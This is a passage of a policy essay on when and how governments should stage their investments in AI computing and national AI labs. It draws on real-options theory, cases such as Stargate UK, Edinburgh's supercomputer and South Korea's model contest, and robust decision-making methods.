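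The British government joined the A300 project in 1967 on condition that airlines ordered enough aircraft, and it withdrew in 1969 when the orders didn't come. A British company kept making the wings at its own risk, and Britain rejoined ten years after withdrawing, with a 20% share. Ministers had followed a sensible rule and used the information available, but they still left what became the most successful project of its kind.

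Stopping too readily therefore also reduces the value of starting now. In the version of the worked example where the government pays 2 first and 8 later, starting now is worth 3.8 if the government always stops after bad news and 1.6 if it never stops. If it always stops after bad news but also cancels one good project in five by mistake, starting now is worth 2.7. If it mistakenly cancels more than three in eight, never stopping would be better.

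The Airbus governments also had reasons for patience that didn't depend on what they had already spent. Airlines wanted cheaper aircraft after the oil shock, and a twin-engined plane the size of the A300 used less fuel than its rivals. A government deciding whether to continue a failing AI project can look for similar outside evidence, such as customers who have tried the product and want more of it.

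### Who holds the option?

The analysis so far assumes that the government decides when to start and stop a project. In many AI projects a private company decides, and the government bears some of the consequences.

In September 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UK, a plan with NVIDIA and Nscale, a British data centre company, to run its models on machines in Britain. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) named Cobalt Park, in the government's new AI Growth Zone in North East England, as one of the sites. OpenAI said it would "explore" taking up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, with the potential to reach 31,000 over time, but it did not promise to rent any.

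OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026. It said it would go ahead when regulation, energy costs and other conditions suited long-term investment, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* reported that OpenAI had called its commitments to the government non-binding, and that nobody had applied for planning permission or begun building at Cobalt Park. Bill McCluggage, a former government technology official, thought OpenAI was probably also reducing its risks before selling shares to the public, and might be pressing ministers for more support.

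OpenAI acted as the theory of waiting recommends. It kept the right to expand, watched costs and policy, and held back when conditions looked poor. The landowner in the earlier field example would have charged £20,000 for a right like this, but OpenAI paid nothing. The government lost little money because little physical work had been done. But a minister could not safely count the 31,000 chips towards the country's future capacity, because only OpenAI could decide whether to deliver them.

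A similar problem arose at Loughton, north-east of London, where Microsoft had agreed in 2025 to lease computing capacity from Nscale. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026) reported that Microsoft confirmed its withdrawal on 19 October 2026. Ingham's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (2026) reported that Nscale remains committed to the £2 billion project, although the date for grid power has slipped to the 2030s. Nscale still has the site but has lost Microsoft as a customer, so a government that had guaranteed its loans would now be exposed to Microsoft's decision.

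A government can protect itself by asking the company to give something up when it leaves. It might charge a fee to reserve grid capacity, or take the reservation back if construction hasn't begun by an agreed date. Some companies would refuse, and the government would learn from that how serious their plans were.

#### The Edinburgh supercomputer

In Edinburgh the government did hold the option, and it used it twice.

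| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | The Conservative government chooses the University of Edinburgh to host an £800 million supercomputer, due in 2025 |
| August 2024 | The new Labour government shelves it |
| June 2025 | The same government revives the project, with up to £750 million |
| June 2026 | Construction begins |
| July 2026 | The search for a hardware supplier begins |
| Early 2028 | EPCC expects the service to start |

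The first machine was an exascale computer, which can do at least a billion billion calculations a second. Its cancellation was part of £1.3 billion of cuts, which also included £500 million for the AI Research Resource, a network of public machines that researchers use for free. BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* reported that the science department defended the cuts by saying the previous government had promised the money without budgeting for it. In November 2024 Peter Kyle told a parliamentary committee that the project "did not exist in the first place", according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024).

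Relying on the promise, the university had already spent £31 million on a new wing to house the machine, as Data Center Dynamics' *University of Edinburgh's vice chancellor lobbies politicians to restore exascale supercomputer funding* reported. Because the university had paid for this first stage, the government could withdraw at almost no cost. The university had committed its money without gaining any right to the machine.

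The cancellation shows that governments can stop a large computing project, but the reason had little to do with the project itself. Ministers cited the budget, and nobody suggested researchers had lost interest in the machine. An option to stop has its theoretical value only if the government uses it when the news about the project is bad. Ministers cancelled a project they still wanted and brought it back ten months later. Cancelling was probably easier because Conservative ministers had made the promise, so Labour ministers had no past decision of their own to defend.

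Mark Parsons, EPCC's director, regrets that the UK didn't move faster, but notes that researchers have used the delay to adapt many common programs to the kind of chips the new machine will use. The worked example leaves out one cost of the delay. The existing national machine, ARCHER2, closed in November 2026, more than a year before its replacement arrives. Parsons calls the decision to close it, made by the public funding body UK Research and Innovation, inexplicable. EPCC's *UK's £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026) cites an independent report that ARCHER2 returned £8 for every £1 invested. EPCC ran ARCHER2 and has an interest in a high figure, but even a much lower return would make a year without a national machine expensive.

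The government has still only partly committed to the revived project. It has promised up to £750 million, and builders are at work. The Cabinet Office (2025) procurement record lists a hardware budget of £300 million to £330 million including VAT, less than half of the total. EPCC doesn't expect to name a supplier until early 2027. If demand looked poor by then, the government could still save most of the hardware money and keep a powered building that could house something else.

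In June 2026 ministers announced another £750 million supercomputer, separate from Edinburgh's. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* makes clear that the money is additional. Edinburgh's machine will mainly do high-precision modelling and simulation, such as climate research, while the new one will join the AI Research Resource and mix several kinds of AI chip. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice from the science department, planned a first phase in early 2028 and the full service in 2029–30. When the notice was published, the department hadn't chosen a site. It reserved the right to drop the process, and would-be hosts had to pay their own costs.

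One part of the plan gives the option to the suppliers. The government has set aside £150 million for an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy new chips that meet an agreed specification. It pays nothing if no company succeeds, but if one does, it has to buy the chips even if by then it would prefer something else. The contract sets a clear limit on the government's loss, and the government has deliberately given up the right to change its mind so that small companies will take the risk of designing the chips.

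## Can small early steps keep the choice open?

A government that fears losing its place can pay to hold it without building anything. Suppose that in the worked example it spends 1 now on a site, a grid connection and a small team. Two years later, it spends the 10 on compute if the news about demand is good and stops if the news is bad. This plan is worth 0.4 × 14 / 1.1 − 1 = 4.1, compared with 2.0 for building now, and the government can lose at most 1 instead of 6.

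Passive waiting is worth 5.1, so a government sure of getting the same chance in two years would waste the 1 it paid for a small early step. The payment makes sense if waiting would forfeit more than about 11% of the good outcome, or if the chance of being shut out is above about 20%. Building everything now makes more sense than waiting only if the forfeited share is above 35% or the chance of being shut out is above 61%. Between the lower and upper thresholds, a country has good reason to take the small step early but not to build everything now.

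The calculation treats the 1 spent on the site and connection as an extra cost. If the full project needs them anyway, its later cost falls to 9, and the plan is worth 4.5. It then beats passive waiting if waiting would forfeit at least about 7%. A connected site also shortens the time to power after good news.

All this assumes that the small step keeps the choice open. The table shows the results if it does so only half the time. Building now is worth 2.0 in every row.

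| Chance of being shut out if nobody holds the place | Wait | Small step that always holds it | Small step that holds it half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 20% | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| 40% | 3.1 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 60% | 2.0 | 4.1 | 2.6 |

With a 40% risk of being shut out, an unreliable step is no better than doing nothing. Planning permission for a site without power is unreliable because power is the scarce part. A letter from a chip supplier without a fixed quantity or date is also unreliable.

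The government may also need to hold its place for longer than two years. If the news takes four years to arrive and the government has to pay another 1 halfway, the plan is worth 2.7. If the news takes six years and the government has to make three payments, the plan is worth 1.5, which is less than building today.

### Learning that comes only from acting

So far the news has arrived whether or not the government did anything. Some things a government can find out only by trying.

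Kevin Roberts and Martin Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, studied projects that cost money in stages and pay off only at the end. The sponsor learns something at each stage about what the finished project will be worth, and can stop after any of them. They showed that it can be right to fund the early stages even when the project as a whole looks like a loss.

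The worked example gives the same result if the chance of strong demand falls from 0.4 to 0.25. The capacity is then worth 9 on average and costs 10, so a finance ministry would reject it. But if a trial costing 1 would show whether demand will be strong, running the trial and building only if the result is good is worth 0.25 × 14 / 1.1 − 1 = 2.2.

Pindyck's *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (1993) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about a project's cost. Technical uncertainty concerns how much time, effort and material the work will take. It favours starting, because an investor learns this only by doing the work, stage by stage. Input cost uncertainty concerns wages and prices, which change whether or not the investor builds. It favours waiting, because the investor can watch them without building.

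A government can follow most of the large questions about AI without paying for a pilot, including how fast the best models improve, what chips will cost and whether Washington will restrict exports. It may need a pilot to learn whether hospital records are clean enough to train a model, whether civil servants will use the model, or how long local contractors take to connect a cluster. A ministry proposing a pilot should be able to say which of these practical questions the pilot will answer.

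The pilot's result also has to be reliable. If the original odds hold, no news will ever arrive on its own, and the pilot still costs 1, then running it beats building at once only if its result is right at least three times in four. A pilot with 50 enthusiastic researchers could easily fall short of that, since the ministry needs to know whether thousands of ordinary users would follow.

### Deploy, pilot or wait

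In Tewari's paper on the "AI waiting paradox," a firm can deploy AI, wait, or run a pilot. A pilot earns nothing from operations but makes the firm better at using AI. The firm's earnings depend on the product of the size of the task (A), its own capability (k), and the quality of the available AI (M). Full deployment has a sunk cost (I). It earns money immediately and teaches the firm something, but captures only part of any later improvement in AI. A firm that pilots or waits can see how much AI has improved, then deploy only if doing so is profitable.

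A pilot that costs p and raises capability by l beats waiting when

p < δ × E[ max(A(k + l)M − I, 0) − max(AkM − I, 0) ]

where δ discounts the future and E means the average over the possible values of M. In words, the pilot must cost less than it adds, on average, to the value of the later decision. A polished demonstration that teaches the firm nothing it can reuse adds nothing, however many people attend it.

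Tewari illustrates the choice with a deployment costing 2, a pilot costing 0.12 and AI whose quality starts at 1.

| Expected quality of AI next period | Share of the improvement that today's system captures | Deploy | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80% | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

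When today's system captures only 20% of the improvement, raising expected quality from 1.8 to 2.4 adds 0.61 to the value of the pilot and 0.11 to the value of deploying. Faster progress therefore makes the pilot much more attractive and strengthens the case for delaying the full commitment. But the share of the improvement that justifies deploying at once falls and then rises as expected quality increases. On these numbers, a firm should deploy at once if its system captures at least 66% of the improvement when expected quality is 1.4, 48% when it is 1.8, and 73% when it is 2.4.

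The pilot does so well partly because Tewari assumes the firm learns twice as much from it as from a full deployment, though it costs only 6% as much. If the firm learned the same amount from each, the pilot's value at an expected quality of 1.8 would fall from 0.12 to −0.04, and the firm should wait. At an expected quality of 2.4, the pilot would still be worth more than waiting, 0.33 against 0.16.

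The model is about firms, and it represents the rivals that make governments hurry only as a fixed cost of delay. Its numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI and says the firm may hold investments that these questions affect. Still, one of Tewari's practical questions suits ministries well: what observation would turn the pilot into a deployment, and what observation would end it?

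### What governments have bought so far

AI Growth Zones come closest to the 1 in the worked example. Nandlall, in *Sovereign AI strategies are converging on bottleneck blueprints*, describes a zone as one decision that combines planning approval, environmental timelines, priority in the grid queue and direct power purchases, and says the government considers grid connection the biggest obstacle for the zones. A zone that can't guarantee power doesn't keep the choice open. A zone also depends on a private firm, which can still leave, as OpenAI did at Cobalt Park. Edinburgh's supercomputing centre took a surer step by installing its power supply early.

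Nandlall, a consultant who advises governments and telecoms operators, thinks the national strategies that work sell access to something scarce that the state controls. France announced €109 billion of AI infrastructure commitments in 2025 with almost no money from its treasury, because it could offer nuclear power at low industrial prices and sites that were ready to use. Much of the capital is foreign, so France may not keep much of the profit. Asking whether the state controls something scarce also helps in judging small early steps. A government can reserve its own land and grid capacity for years at little cost, but it doesn't reserve any such resource by subsidizing foreign chips.

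The UK government's £150 million advance market commitment binds it to buy inference chips, which run finished models, if they outperform the best on the market. The winning chips go into the AI Research Resource, where researchers can try them on many kinds of work. The government planned to buy the first chips in summer 2026 and kept another £250 million for more specialised chips as the designs mature, so it can learn from the first purchase before making the second.

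Ministers supported the plan by pointing to the market for AI chips, which may reach $1 trillion in the early 2030s. A 5% share would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue. Most of that revenue would pay for staff, materials and factories that could have produced something else, so the gain to the country would be smaller. If the gain were a tenth of one year's revenue, or $5 billion, the £150 million (about $200 million) would pay for itself only if it raised Britain's chance of winning that share by at least four percentage points. Ministers would have to show why they expect an increase that large.

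The UK also gives start-ups free time on public machines. The Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that the fund received over 200 applications in three months for more than 67 million hours of chip time, enough to keep about 7,600 chips running continuously for a year. The government responded by doubling the allocation. The applications are useful evidence for a ministry wondering whether anyone would use a bigger machine, but people ask for more of anything free, so the hours requested are a poor measure of what the work is worth. The ministry would learn more by recording what each grant produced and whether the company later paid for its own computing.

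Japan's GENIAC programme attaches conditions to similar help. It subsidises computing for domestic model developers against delivery milestones, so officials have a set date on which they can stop funding. In the first round, in 2024, the Tokyo company Preferred Networks trained a 100-billion-parameter model from scratch and reported that it could compete with OpenAI's GPT-4 on Japanese tasks. That is good evidence that a modest grant can build skills, but it doesn't show whether Japanese firms now choose the model over American ones. Nandlall worries that grants are too slow, because governments award them by financial year while chips improve by the generation.

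### South Korea's elimination contest

South Korea has taken the small-steps approach furthest. According to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026), the government launched a contest in June 2025 to build a Korean model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. It chose five teams, lent them chips and planned to eliminate some teams in each round.

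The first evaluation, in January 2026, removed the teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI, and the start-up Motif Technologies then joined. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reported that the second evaluation, in August, removed Motif and left those three teams. The third is under way, and the ministry expects to name two finalists in February 2027.

The rounds were cheap. Officials put the cost of chips for the third round at about 40 billion won per team, or 120 billion won ($90 million) in total (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*). The government also showed that it could stop funding a well-known company, which many programmes never manage. But Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, admitted that elimination had stigmatised the losers.

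It is more doubtful whether the contest measured a team's ability to approach the frontier. It eliminated Motif, the best candidate by that standard, even though Motif's model scored 47 on an index of AI performance run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis and the ministry ranked it the best model from outside the United States and China. Benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points, experts' judgements for 35 and users' for 25. *Second Round of Dokpamo* (Han, 2026) gives Motif's scores as 24.6, 27.1 and 14.1 respectively, which were above the four-team average on benchmarks and below it on the other two, especially with users. That weighting is reasonable for choosing a model for Korean offices, but less so for finding the team most able to approach the frontier.

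Even Motif was well short of the original goal of 95% of the best model's score. Artificial Analysis, in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (2026), scored Anthropic's leading model at 65 in November, so Motif's 47 is about 72% of the best score.

The government has since announced a separate frontier programme, due to start in March 2027, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public investment. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won would buy 10,000 of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips and the rest training data, with private investors matching the total. The contest had given each team about 1,000 chips. Ryu said the companies in the contest had told the ministry that competing at the frontier would need pooled resources.

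In one sense this is how staged investment should work. The third round costs less than 3% of the public money for the new programme, and officials learned from the earlier rounds that splitting chips among rivals would not close the gap. But the ministry could probably have learned that by asking the companies in 2025. The contest did produce three experienced teams and a comparison between them.

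The contest also created obligations, and small steps are harder to stop once someone has earned a reward from them. Ryu wants to consider the finalists' expectations when choosing who runs the frontier programme, without letting them distort the choice. The finalists may join that programme or concentrate on models for particular industries. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University, quoted by Lee (2026) in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, doubts that the contest needs to continue, since companies and public bodies would choose the frontier model if it succeeded.

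### Is a lab that trails the frontier worth having?

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) rejects small steps towards a national lab altogether. Leicht was writing about "fast-followers", companies that stay a few months behind the leaders, in June 2026, just after the United States cut off Fable 5.

A country has no reason to pay for a trailing lab in either of two cases. In the first, Washington keeps the best models to itself, and a country's wealth and security depend on having them. A trailing lab cannot provide that capability. In the second, access stays open, so the country can buy better models than its own lab makes and should spend its money on using them well.

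Leicht adds that followers will fall further behind just when a country would need them. They learn by copying the outputs of better models, and they can't copy models that nobody outside a few American organisations can use. The leaders also speed up their research with their best coding agents, which followers don't have. So a small lab would not stop the country from falling behind. Leicht concludes that countries should either pay for a full frontier project, at a guessed cost of $500 billion over four years, or not try.

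This is a convincing answer to the claim that a small national lab is a cheap way to reach the frontier. It is less convincing when access is only partly restricted. In June, foreign users lost access to two new models for at least 18 days but kept the older ones. The United States could also ration access, raise its price or release models to allies a year late. In those cases, a domestic model a few months behind the frontier would be useful, but only to the extent that it was better or safer than free open-weight models, which is hard for a small lab to achieve.

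It is hard to show that a national lab would pay for itself by improving a country's bargaining position. Suppose a country pays foreign companies £5 billion a year for AI. A lab costing £1 billion would pay for itself if it won the country a 4% discount for five years. That discount sounds modest, and Leicht accepts that followers weaken American developers' leverage a little. But Chinese open-weight models already put pressure on American prices, so only the additional discount won by the lab would count.

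Skills are a better argument for small early steps, and Leicht's plan supports it. The plan budgets about $25 billion to buy roughly half of the existing AI companies in the participating countries for their teams, data and designs. Those companies are followers, so they would be worth something even in the scenario where Leicht calls followers useless. Leicht also warns that much of the knowledge about building frontier models spreads when researchers change jobs, and that this may soon stop as labs become more secretive. A country without anyone who has trained a large model could not quickly start building frontier models or contribute much to a joint project.

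A government also has work it can't send abroad. A tax authority or an intelligence agency may want a model trained on its own records, and Leicht grants that followers are useful for this and for secure access where the best model isn't necessary. The agency could start from an open-weight model, so it needs a machine and a capable team more than a lab that trains models from scratch.

These uses justify paying for people who can run, check and adapt models, but not much more. South Korea's programme tests how far this case extends. According to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*, Ryu considers it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies and aims to come close to China's best open models. That is a fast-follower strategy by Leicht's definition, despite the programme's name. Ryu says such a model would solve a great many problems, which is probably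 true, but the Chinese models could solve most of them too. The remaining problems, mainly in national security, have to justify the 4.7 trillion won.

### Buying the capacity to regulate

Some early spending goes towards the ability to regulate AI rather than towards buying it. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should keep their choices open by avoiding heavy rules for now and building the ability to regulate well later, if it becomes clear that they must. Their case assumes that AI as important as the industrial revolution is a real possibility within ten years, that nobody knows what form it will take, and that some government oversight is inevitable if it arrives. It also assumes that the necessary institutions take years to build, so waiting for clear news would be too slow, as it would be with data centres that take a long time to construct.

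The measures are mostly about information and people. Developers would report their safety test results and security precautions to a government office, and independent auditors would check both. The law would protect employees who disclose serious dangers. Governments would test frontier models themselves, set security standards to stop foreign states from stealing them, and pay enough to hire experts. They might also keep a reserve of private specialists for emergencies.

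Winter and Bullock also want rules that regulators can update. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after a final training run that apparently cost less than $6 million. If the governor had not vetoed the bill, the legislature would have had to pass another law to correct the threshold.

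They want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on this. They argue that even with a 95% chance of wasting the money, the other 5% would justify it many times over. The same reasoning would justify almost any project with some chance of helping, so it can't show that a particular measure is worthwhile. The better argument is that the measures take little money or effort. Under a US reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and its successor dropped, about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months. Bullock (2026) points to the early success of the UK's AI Security Institute, which has ten times the funding of its American counterpart.

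The risk is that a government with new powers will find reasons to use them. The worked example has the same weakness, because the small step pays off only if the government builds because of good news, not because it already owns a site. Winter and Bullock rely on elected politicians to supervise the regulators, and they deliberately leave wider emergency powers out of their list. But an unprepared government won't necessarily show restraint. Leicht calls the export controls that shut down Fable 5 the sharpest sword that US officials had at short notice.

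This capacity gives a middle power no share of the profits from AI and no guarantee of access. Its regulators would also learn less than American ones, because most frontier companies are in the United States. But the capacity can help with the decision to buy, because officials who test the newest models are better placed to interpret news about AI than a ministry that relies on its suppliers for information.

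## How can a government choose when nobody agrees on the odds?

The worked example uses a 0.4 chance of strong demand for public compute and a 0.6 chance of weak demand, and most of its results depend on those two numbers. Building now loses 2 on average if the chance of strong demand is 0.2, gains 2 if it is 0.4, and gains 8 if it is 0.7. A ministry can find out what chips cost, but nobody can reliably tell it the odds. Estimates differ, and many of the people who offer them have a stake in the decision because they sell chips, run labs or want a budget.

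*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study by Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) at the research institute RAND, calls this problem deep uncertainty. It exists when analysts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, how the system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how good each outcome would be. The phrase came from a 2001 talk on climate policy by Kenneth Arrow, whose work on nature reserves helped start the theory of waiting.

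National AI spending involves all of these disagreements. Weeds's model and Kulatilaka and Perotti's have different implications for racing because they rest on different assumptions about how long a first mover keeps its lead. A finance ministry and a security adviser can expect the same outcomes and still rank them differently. As for the odds, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, describe the strategic debate about advanced AI as polarised.

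Governments usually settle on a best guess and choose the plan that suits it. Lempert and colleagues warned that the parties may never accept the guess, so nothing happens, or they may accept it and adopt a plan that works only if the guess is right.

### Looking for the futures where a plan fails

Their alternative, robust decision making, begins with the plan and searches for futures in which it would do badly. A robust plan does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, judged by the values of everyone with a say. It needn't be the best plan for any single future. A government considering public compute would apply the method like this:

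1. Analysts list the choices (build, wait or take a small step), the uncertainties outside the government's control (demand, chip prices, grid dates, US export rules), the models that connect choices to results, and the measures people would use to judge them. A finance ministry might want the net benefit in pounds. A health ministry might ask whether hospitals would still have a working model during a cut-off.
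2. A computer combines the uncertainties into hundreds or even millions of futures and calculates how each choice would do in each one. Nobody has to say how likely any future is.
3. The analysts look for what the bad futures have in common. They might find that building now does badly mainly when demand is weak and used chips have lost most of their value.
4. They change the plan to deal with that weakness, perhaps by ordering the chips in two batches, and run it through the futures again.
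5. They choose signposts, which are observations that would warn the government that a bad future is approaching, and decide in advance how it should respond.

Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on global sustainable development over the twenty-first century. They used a simple computer model called Wonderland and four measures of success, which differed in whose welfare counted and how much the environment mattered. No fixed policy proved robust, whether it kept to the current course or made a crash effort. The plan that did best set environmental targets ten years ahead and adjusted policy every year to reach them, unless the cost became too high. The team also tested the plan against surprises invented by a group of RAND experts.

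This was a demonstration on a simple model, and the team made no recommendations for real policy. Flexible plans may also do better in a simulation than in government, because the computer adjusts policy every year without fail. Ministers cancelled Edinburgh's supercomputer and revived it ten months later in response to the budget, not to news about computing.

### Pathways and signposts

In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) developed the last step into a planning method of its own, which they illustrated with water management in the Rhine delta. Planners ask whether each measure works and under what conditions it would stop working. A dike, for example, may be adequate only until the sea has risen by a certain amount. The planners then draw a map, similar to a metro map, showing which measures a government could still switch to when one stops working.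 The plan consists of a few actions to take now, the map, and the signposts that officials monitor to decide when to switch.

The small early step in the worked example has such a limit. Holding a site costs 1 every two years, and a government that expects to need three payments would do better to build today. So the map needs an exit after about four years, such as renting capacity abroad or giving the grid connection to another user.

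Signposts can also help people who disagree about the odds. Suppose three ministers put the chance of strong demand at 20%, 40% and 60%, and all of them see a 40% chance that latecomers will be shut out. If the small step reliably holds the place, it has the highest expected value for all three, though only narrowly for the minister who says 20%. They can therefore agree on what to do now while still disagreeing about demand.

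Once the government has paid for the site, each minister should want to build when their own estimate of the chance of strong demand passes about 83%. Suppose the existing public machines are fully booked in a given month 80% of the time if demand will be strong, but only 20% of the time if it will be weak. If each month's bookings were independent evidence, the most optimistic minister would want to build after one fully booked month, the second after two in a row and the third after three. The ministers could therefore agree today to build after three fully booked months in a row. In practice, bookings tend to be similar from one month to the next, so a sensible trigger would require a longer run.

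### The Colorado River

The best-known large application of robust decision making is in planning for the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people in seven US states and irrigates more than 4.5 million acres. Planners had traditionally relied on historical flows, but climate change made the past a poor guide. In 2010 the states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages the river's dams, began a study of supply and demand up to 2060. RAND first tested the method for the bureau in a pilot, and the bureau then used it for the study itself.

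The analysts combined many possible river flows with six scenarios for demand and two for how the reservoirs would operate. They simulated each of the resulting 23,508 futures month by month, using a model of the river's 12 main reservoirs. One aim was to keep Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet. The existing system was likely to miss this target when the river's long-term flow fell below about 18.5 cubic kilometres a year and flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 16.

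The study then tested four packages of measures, such as conservation, water reuse and desalination. In the simulations, managers added the next measure on the list only when the levels of two reservoirs or the last five years' flow fell below set thresholds. In futures where the river was drying, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A package focused on the environment protected the lake less well but cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion a year.

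Bloom (2015) extended the study and compared these flexible plans with two fixed ones. Regret was the extra water supply the system would have needed or had bought unnecessarily. Carrying on as before led to large regret in dry futures, and building everything at once did so in wet ones. The flexible plans still had some regret, but they balanced it better.

After the study, the states went ahead with the measures they were least likely to regret. The analysis also found that in many plausible futures none of the four packages would be enough. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) traces the bureau's interest in these methods to the 2012 study, and calls the severity and length of the basin's continuing drought unexpected. So the method gave seven states with competing interests a shared understanding of the danger and a list of first steps, but it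 didn't secure the river's supply.

A government planning compute would have less information than planners on the Colorado River, who have long records of its flow and a detailed model of its reservoirs that all the states use. There is no comparable model of what a public machine is worth to a country.

### A regret table for the worked example

A ministry can do a small version of the analysis by hand. Regret, as the statistician Leonard Savage defined it in 1951, is how much less a choice yields in a scenario than the best choice for that scenario would have. The table shows each choice's gain in three scenarios from the worked example, with its regret in brackets.

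| | Strong demand, chance still open | Strong demand, closed to latecomers | Weak demand | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit now | 14 (0) | 14 (0) | −6 (6) | 6 |
| Wait | 12.7 (1.3) | 0 (14) | 0 (0) | 14 |
| Small step first | 11.7 (2.3) | 11.7 (2.3) | −1 (1) | 2.3 |

The minimax regret rule picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the small step. In each of the three scenarios, the small step falls at most 2.3 short of the best choice, though it is never the best.

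Clifford's asymmetric bet is much like this table without the bottom row. He compared the harm from investing too little with the harm from investing too much and chose the smaller one. With only those two choices, committing now is better, at 6 against 14. Adding the small step changes the answer, so it matters a great deal whether a cheaper step would keep the same chance.

The result fails if the small step doesn't hold the country's place. In the middle scenario, the government then loses the 1 it paid and misses a gain of 14, so its regret is 15 and committing now becomes the better choice. A robust-decision analyst would try to repair that weakness, for example with a firmer hold such as a connected site with a guaranteed date for power. The government could pay up to 4.7 for this hold without its largest regret exceeding that of building now. If no hold is available at any price, the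 government could build 70% of the machine now and the rest after good news. Its largest regret would then be 4.2 instead of 6, provided that benefits shrink in proportion to the machine's size.

Wald's maximin rule gives a different answer. It picks the option with the best worst outcome. Since waiting can never lose money, the rule chooses waiting, even if the prize were a thousand times larger. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, although the two agree only in special cases. Maximin suits a government that couldn't survive a loss of 6, but few advocates or sceptics of AI spending think the UK is in that position.

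Minimax regret takes into account the size of the prize but not its probability. If strong demand would make the capacity worth more than 65, committing now has a lower maximum regret than the small step, whether the chance of strong demand is 60% or 1%. At 1%, a government that built for a prize of 65 would lose 5.4 on average.

The usual test, Bayesian expected value, avoids that mistake. With the original odds and an even chance that latecomers are shut out, the expected value is 4.1 for the small step, 2.5 for waiting and 2.0 for committing now. Its drawback is that someone has to supply the probabilities.

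### Where judgement comes back in

The choice of scenarios can decide the result of a regret analysis, even though the method looks neutral because nobody has to state any odds. If the ministry removes the middle column of the table, the largest regrets become 6 for committing now, 1.3 for waiting and 2.3 for the small step, so waiting comes out best. An official who dislikes the project could get this result just by calling the middle scenario implausible.

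This issue has come up in British infrastructure planning. The National Energy System Operator, which plans the electricity grid, has chosen investments by minimax regret under the name "least worst regret". The energy regulator Ofgem discussed concerns about the practice in *Decision making for future energy systems* (2020), and Dent, Wilson and Zachary (2025) called its apparent objectivity "illusory" in *CSNP*, a note for the operator. One reply is that arguing about whether to include a scenario can be more useful than arguing about its probability. For example, officials can investigate grid queues and chip supply, which partly determine whether latecomers would be shut out.

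Another weakness is that the ranking of two choices can depend on a third that nobody wants. Suppose a supplier adds a double-sized machine to the ministry's list. It costs 20 and is worth 39 if demand is strong and 5 if demand is weak, so the government ends up 19 ahead or 15 behind. Its largest regret is 15, so nobody would pick it. But it raises the best result under strong demand from 14 to 19, which raises the small step's largest regret to 7.3, while the largest regret from committing to the original machine is still 6. The supplier's offer therefore changes the government's choice from the small step to a full commitment.

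Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, found that this kind of reversal is very common with minimax regret. Dent and colleagues warn that interested parties can exploit it. Defenders of minimax regret can cite the economist Jörg Stoye, who set out a list of plausible rules for rational choice that only minimax regret satisfies. The ministry can also protect itself by letting every option be staged. A small step followed by the double-sized machine would have a largest regret of 2.7, so staging would win again. Allowing staging would not necessarily prevent other manipulations.

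In *CSNP*, the main report that Dent's note accompanied, Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025) tested how sensitive the grid operator's method was to small changes in cost. Their example had four scenarios and five possible upgrades, which could be combined in 32 ways. Building all five had the smallest maximum regret, but when they raised its cost by £10 million (0.04%) in one scenario, the method dropped one of the upgrades.

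Choosing the wrong combination would have cost little, since the two must have been almost equally good. Palmer and colleagues' more useful finding came from a robust Bayesian analysis, which calculates expected costs for many different sets of probabilities. Before the change, building all five upgrades was best in 99.4% of them. Afterwards, the new favourite was best in only 57%, so planners would know that the choice was close. They recommended that the operator switch to this method.

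#### How to count the futures

Counting futures also brings weights back, because someone has to choose which futures the computer tries. *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* examined this in the Colorado basin with four sets of futures. Three were based on recent history, climate projections, and reconstructions of the distant past, and the fourth spanned a wide range covering all three. The paper warned that sampling assumptions could change which policies look most robust.

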